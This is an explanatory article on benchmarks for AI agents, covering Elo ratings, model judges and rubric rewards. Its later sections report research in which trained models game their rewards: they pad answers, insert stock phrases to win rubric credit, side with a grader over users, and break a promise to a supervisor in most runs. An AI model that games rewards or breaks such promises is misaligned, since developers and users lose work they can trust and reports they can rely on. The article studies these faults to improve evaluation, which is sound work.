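At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating and the highest rubric pass rate. It passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Among the stronger models, the pass rate fell from about 55% on checks that required only the prompt to about 40% on checks that required five or more files.

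Someone deciding whether to use an agent can interpret these figures without knowing how other agents did, whereas an Elo rating only shows how an agent compares with others. If synthetic matches compare agents one check at a time, pass rates of 60% and 50% produce the same 35-point Elo gap as pass rates of 15% and 5%. The scale sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, so a model rated 1811 should win about 99% of its matches against it.

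A further conversion takes the rating into the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks:

index component = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A rating of 1811 becomes 1311/2000, or about 0.66. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so that rating contributes 9.8 points out of 100. A lead of 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64% of matches, adds only 0.75 index points.

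The component's value depends on the anchor and on the limits of 500 and 2500, all of which Artificial Analysis chose, so 0.66 is not a pass rate. The firm freezes a model's rating in the index when it adds the model, to keep the index stable. The model's rating on the live leaderboard can still change as new models and matches arrive, so the two ratings may differ.

### Which leads the intervals support

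Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists the current ratings. The table shows the top nine entries and the twelfth, with their GDPval-AA ratings for comparison. The words in brackets are effort settings, and a dash means that the model isn't in the top 15 on GDPval-AA:

| Rank | Model | AA-Briefcase | Interval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1811 | 1802–1821 | 1838 |
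| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1796 | 1786–1807 | 1866 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1781 | 1770–1792 | 1830 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 1758 | 1749–1768 | 1836 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 1737 | 1728–1748 | 1753 |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) | 1736 | 1726–1747 | 1742 |
| 7 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1729 | 1719–1739 | 1857 |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 1697 | 1686–1708 | – |
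| 9 | Qwen4 Max | 1685 | 1675–1697 | 1809 |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 1662–1682 | 1856 |

On AA-Briefcase, the interval for second-ranked Opus 5.5 overlaps with those of Sonnet 5.5 in first place and Fable 5.2 in third, so Opus could plausibly be level with either. Sonnet is clearly ahead of Fable. The intervals of the models ranked fifth to seventh also overlap, as do those of the eighth and ninth. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, however. If the errors are independent, Sonnet's 15-point lead over Opus is about twice its standard error, which makes it borderline significant.

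These intervals are surprisingly narrow for 91 tasks. An interval of ±10 points implies a standard error of about 5, which would require roughly 4,600 independent matches against equally strong opponents with known ratings, or about 50 per task. But an agent submits only once per task, and judging the same submission repeatedly provides little information about how the agent would do on a new task. Synthetic matches are especially easy to multiply because they reuse the same rubric verdicts. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how agents would perform on other work, particularly since all the tasks come from four projects.

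The top six entries are all Claude models, and Claude models are also on both panels. This could reflect some self-preference, but being on the panels doesn't guarantee a top rank, since GPT models are also on both and none is in the top 15.

### GDPval-AA, with comparisons only

GDPval-AA uses pairwise comparisons without a rubric. Its top six models are rated closer together than AA-Briefcase's, and its intervals are wider, at about ±22 to ±27 points. The interval of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, overlaps with those of the models ranked second to sixth.

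Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 10 Elo points on GDPval-AA and by 124 on AA-Briefcase, gaps that correspond to expected scores of about 49% and 33% against Opus. The rubric may account for part of the difference, but AA-Briefcase also has different tasks with many more files, so the two leaderboards can't show how much.

GDPval-AA has changed its judges and its scale several times:

| Version | Start | Judge | Fixed point of the scale |
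|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | An earlier baseline |
| 2 | June 2026 | Panel of three, with newer models from September | Human experts at 1000 |
| 2.1 | September 2026 | Same panel | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 |

Ratings from different versions are not comparable. Version 2 has different judges and a different baseline from version 1, and it gives agents 250 turns instead of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1753 points on version 1, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. Its successor, Opus 4.8, had 1638 on version 2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 115-point difference therefore does not show that Opus 4.8 is worse.

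Version 2.1 changed only the scale and the fitting method, and Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same. However, the ratings changed considerably. The news digest *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on version 2, and Artificial Analysis now lists it at 1730.

AA-Briefcase has the same problem despite keeping its anchor. Opus 5 had 1720 points at its release and has 1653 on version 1.1, although the model itself hasn't changed. The new fitting method allows for judges' errors, which usually widens gaps between ratings, so it doesn't readily explain on its own why Opus 5's lead over the anchor shrank. New comparison judges and new competitors may have contributed. The 67-point drop lowers the index by half a point.

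### Mollick's criticism

In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, called GDPval-AA "not a good benchmark" in a post on X. He objected that Gemini 3.1 was judging other models on public questions, which he said "tells us nothing" (quoted in gentic.news, *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed and called the benchmark "noisy but fine".

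Some evidence supports the use of model judges. Rankings from single model judges have often come close to rankings from human votes, and even weak judges' preferences can correlate with correctness on questions with known answers. Notes on a podcast with the firm's founders, *Artificial Analysis: The Independent Ratings Agency of AI*, also report that extensive tests of the earlier Gemini judge found no self-preference, though it could still have other biases, such as a preference for length or polish.

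The panel in version 2 addresses part of the criticism. If one judge favours models from its own family, it now decides only about a third of the comparisons. The panel doesn't help with biases that all three judges share. The tasks are also still public, so developers can train agents on them and use similar judges to grade the results.

Mollick made much the same complaint about version 2 in June. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) summarises the objections as AI judges, public questions and an unclear human baseline. The last objection has some merit. Human experts are rated 1000, so Opus 4.8's rating of 1638 implies that its work should beat an expert's about 97.5% of the time. It is doubtful whether clients would agree, because the figure depends on model judges' opinion of human work.

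Version 2.1 no longer uses human work as its fixed point, which removes the doubtful baseline but also the scale's most direct link to what professionals produce. Artificial Analysis reduced GDPval-AA's weight in the index from 20% in June to 10% in September, then removed the benchmark in October. AA-Briefcase, which joined the index in September, addresses the problem of public questions by keeping its tasks private, but it still relies entirely on model judges. Having professionals judge a sample of the same pairs would answer Mollick's main objection better than adding a fourth model.

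### What human graders add

OpenAI's original benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), took its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Experts indicated which submission they preferred and explained why in writing, according to the researchers' conference summary. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work.

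GDPval-AA kept the public tasks and the comparison of submissions but replaced the expert judges with models, so that every new model could be rated quickly. An experienced accountant's preference for a spreadsheet is evidence that accountants would value it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, that conclusion also depends on how closely the model's judgments match an accountant's. Human preference doesn't prove correctness either, because experts can overlook mistakes or be swayed by good formatting.

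Experts can also grade each submission against a fixed standard instead of comparing two submissions. Suppose two agents have equal ratings on AA-Briefcase, and the partners of a consulting firm grade 50 reports from each. They might accept 30 of the first agent's reports and only 15 of the second's.

The firm would then know which agent to use, but the result wouldn't prove that the model judges had made mistakes. The firm's reports may require different skills than the benchmark's tasks, and the combined rating also rewards presentation, which the partners may care less about. The partners could rule out these explanations only by grading the benchmark's own submissions on the same qualities the judges assessed.

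Model judges might also prefer work by models to better work by people. Agents would then appear further ahead of professionals than they are, and their ratings on version 2 of GDPval-AA, which put human experts at 1000, would have been too high. The agents' ranking relative to each other could still be accurate if the judges didn't undervalue any agent's work in the same way.

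## Training agents against rubric scores

Developers can use rubric scores to train an agent as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, gets a number called a reward for each attempt, and is then adjusted so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. The reward can come from an answer key or tests for mathematics and code, and from a judge with a rubric for medical advice or legal memos.

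### From score to reward

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. A judge applies the rubric to each attempt, and the score becomes its reward.
3. A program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

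Suppose four attempts at the Larkfield memo score 85, 70, 70 and 55. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 10.6, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever was different about the first attempt, whether that was careful reading or a trick.

A judge's mistake only distorts a score in an evaluation, but a systematic mistake becomes an incentive when the scores are used for training, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Suppose the judge gives credit for noting Larkfield's lapsed policy to any memo with the stock phrase "check that all insurance policies are current". Memos with that phrase score higher, so the model learns to put it in every memo without opening the insurance files.

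The incentives can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. A weighted sum gives the same credit for a criterion whether meeting it takes an hour of analysis or one sentence, so meeting the easy criteria raises the reward with the least effort. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

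### Higher scores and worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, with different rewards built from medical rubrics and scored the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, the kind of score studies usually report, is based on detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is based on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as whether an urgent referral is clear.

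| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose by 5.5 points, appropriateness fell by more than half, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

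The physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. On a separate set of responses labelled by physicians, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. Judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. Among pairs with a consistent winner, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%.

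Length alone doesn't explain the damage, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. The training material didn't cause the damage either, since a model trained only to imitate example answers from the same collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness.

Changing how the criteria added up did help. The researchers' method, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. With Wₖ for the total weight of group k, and Gₖ = 1 if the answer meets every criterion in it and 0 otherwise,

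reward = Σ WₖGₖ / Σ Wₖ

Under ProRubric, mentioning one more symptom earns nothing unless the rest of its group is right. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names an error that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. In the test with edited answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk procedure raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8.

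Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, but this could be chance, since each method had only three training runs. A single score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, so strict all-or-nothing groups aren't essential. Preventing any criterion from earning credit by itself seems to matter more.

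None of these rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so content that scores well in one group can offset failure in another, and answers after training with it still averaged 9,800 characters. The harm from a weighted sum depends on the subject. On the same criteria for every subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

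### Three ways to add a veto

A failure clause cancels only its own group's share of the reward. A veto can also cancel the whole reward, as it does in several benchmarks, or only the part the model has exploited.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the judge concludes that the model has exploited a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required "a script", and the model returned Python code. The judge added a veto criterion requiring a broadcast script. With r for the share of all criteria met, and v = 1 for each veto criterion that the answer passes and 0 for each it fails,

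reward = r × v₁ × v₂ × …

If the Python answer failed only the new criterion out of ten, its reward would fall from 0.9 to 0. Li and colleagues tested the veto on Qwen2.5 7B, without the part of CARE that sharpens ordinary criteria. The model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 80.8 when the anti-exploit criteria only counted towards the average.

A veto also makes a badly chosen criterion more harmful. When the judge had no reference answer, human checkers agreed with 67.1% of its decisions about exploits, down from 99.1%. The model's InfoBench score fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 it reached with the original rubric and no vetoes.

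Yu and colleagues set their vetoes before training, for a model that answers questions about images. They divide the criteria into essential and additional ones, and score each from 0 to 1. With w for the weights and s for the scores,

- reward = 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1;
- otherwise, reward = Σ ws.

Suppose two essential criteria have weights of 0.3 each and the additional criteria have weights that add up to 0.4. An answer that fails one essential criterion and meets everything else has a weighted sum of 0.7 but gets no reward. If it earns half credit on that criterion instead, its reward is 0.85. An answer that earns only half credit on both essential criteria also gets no reward, as does one that contains repetition loops or mixes languages.

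The full method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, compared with rewarding only a checkable final answer. This doesn't show how much the veto contributed, because the method also adds criteria and changes how they are checked. For many criteria, a model only extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The checks still wrongly gave credit on 18% of criteria when answers were designed to fool them, so a veto can miss deliberate exploits.

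Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, cancel only part of the reward. Their image generator gets a preference reward from a Bradley–Terry model trained on about five million human votes. It also gets rubric rewards for including what the prompt requests and, when the prompt calls for strict adherence, for leaving out anything else. After a first round of training, the generator sometimes added garbled text or made storybook illustrations look like photographs, so the researchers wrote detectors for both faults.

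Let p be the preference reward, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and q the sum of the rubric rewards. With v = 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise,

reward = p − v × max(p, 0) + q

If p is 1.5 and q is 0.4, an image without an exploit gets a reward of 1.9, and one with garbled text gets 0.4. If p is −0.5, the detector doesn't change the reward. The detector never adds reward, so a dull image can't gain any merely by containing no garbled text.

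With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the generator trained with the one-sided veto beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons. When Ban and colleagues added a reward for passing the detectors, the generator won only 52.6%. A generator trained without detectors won 64.2%, so the veto avoided the harm of the added reward but did not raise the overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto-trained generator's wins, compared with 3% for the one trained without detectors. Averaging the weights of these two generators raised the win rate to 66.0%, and human voters on Arena rated the combined generator 69 Elo points above the original. All these results come from single training runs.

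### When every attempt fails

A veto that sets the reward to zero has a cost in training. If all eight attempts fail it, every reward equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt independently passes with probability a, the share of groups in which all eight fail is

(1 − a)⁸

This is 6% if a is 0.3, but 43% if a is 0.1 and 66% if a is 0.05. A strict veto therefore wastes the most training on tasks that the model finds hardest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar effect when it merged each medical rubric into one all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the sets of eight attempts, all eight received the same reward. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

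The three veto methods leave different amounts to learn from:

- CARE's formula gives every attempt zero if all of them fail a veto. This should be fairly rare, because CARE adds a veto only after seeing an exploit, and the reference answer shows that a valid response is possible. The model in training may still be unable to produce one.
- Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion before applying the veto. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on an essential criterion become 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5. The best attempt then counts as partly successful and can earn a reward. If all four score 0, they stay at 0 and there is nothing to learn.
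- Ban and colleagues' veto leaves the rubric rewards in place. Even if all the images contain garbled text, the generator can still learn which one best matches the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also filter the training tasks, but to address the opposite problem, which is that a model learns little from tasks it can already do. They make eight trial attempts at each task and drop it if no attempt completely fails an essential criterion. They keep tasks on which every attempt fails.

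*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits a veto to one part of the reward for agents that use tools. It scores each run from −1 to 1 on tool choice, tool inputs, response safety and helpfulness, then takes a weighted average. Breaking a strict rule brings a penalty only in the part that rule belongs to. With equal weights and a penalty score of −1, an agent that used a forbidden tool but did everything else perfectly would get (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The agent still gets a signal to learn from, but high scores on other parts can offset a serious violation. A run that hits the length limit gets −0.5, whatever it achieved.

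Training with RUBAS reduced Qwen3 8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, but the model's score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A simpler reward, which gave credit only for refusing harmful tasks and for using permitted tools on the others, reduced the risk score to 24.2%. Training with that simpler reward repeatedly left another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, unable to call tools properly. RUBAS avoided this problem but lowered that model's risk score only from 37.1% to 28.2%. Programs check all of RUBAS's criteria except whether the agent refused, so these results are weak evidence about rewards that depend mainly on a model judge.

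### Siding with the grader

Training can teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Closing loopholes one at a time doesn't address this broader habit. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers, and a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4.

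Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use "reward-seeking" to describe a model that aims to please its grader. This is hard to measure because such a model behaves like one that aims to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Stating a conflict between grader and user in the prompt isn't a reliable test, since a model may recognise the test and side with the user in the expectation that graders will reward that.

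The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For the first copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the second, they stated the reverse. Then

grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it

where the style is the one that the first copy's documents say the grader rewards. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

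The researchers tested four stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew during training when the documents contrasted the grader with users or with OpenAI's leadership, but changed much less when they contrasted users with leadership. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a clear rise on two of the four main evaluations and mixed evidence on the other two.

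A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
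|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also broke its promise in about 87% of runs before seeing any of the documents. It became mostly honest only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

To check the method, they applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The o3 results are harder to apply to today's agents because o3 is an old model and the tested versions lacked the safety training that normally precedes a release.

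### Testing an agent with the judge that trained it

An evaluation that uses the training judge, or a close relative of it, can miss the very faults that training has taught. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a direct comparison. The training rewards came from Doubao-mini, and two judges graded the same answers afterwards:

| Judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
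| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |

Judged by Doubao-lite alone, the gain would have looked three times as large and the loss less than a third as large. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek failed rose from about 28% for the untrained model's answers to 44% to 46% for the trained model's. Appropriateness scores from a third judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 33.7 to 14.4, which supported DeepSeek's verdict.

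Training an agent against a judge's scores can fit its work to the judge's blind spots even when the two models are unrelated, so this problem is distinct from a judge's preference for its own writing. Training also makes corrections based on earlier error rates less reliable, because the agent may since have learned which mistakes the judge misses.

An evaluation is more informative when it uses a judge from another developer and criteria not used in training. These measures help less against reward-seeking, because an agent that recognises an evaluation may adapt to what it expects the new judge to reward, and its good score may not carry over to ungraded work. A law firm could look for this by having its lawyers check memos the agent wrote for ordinary client matters, where nothing in the task suggests a test.
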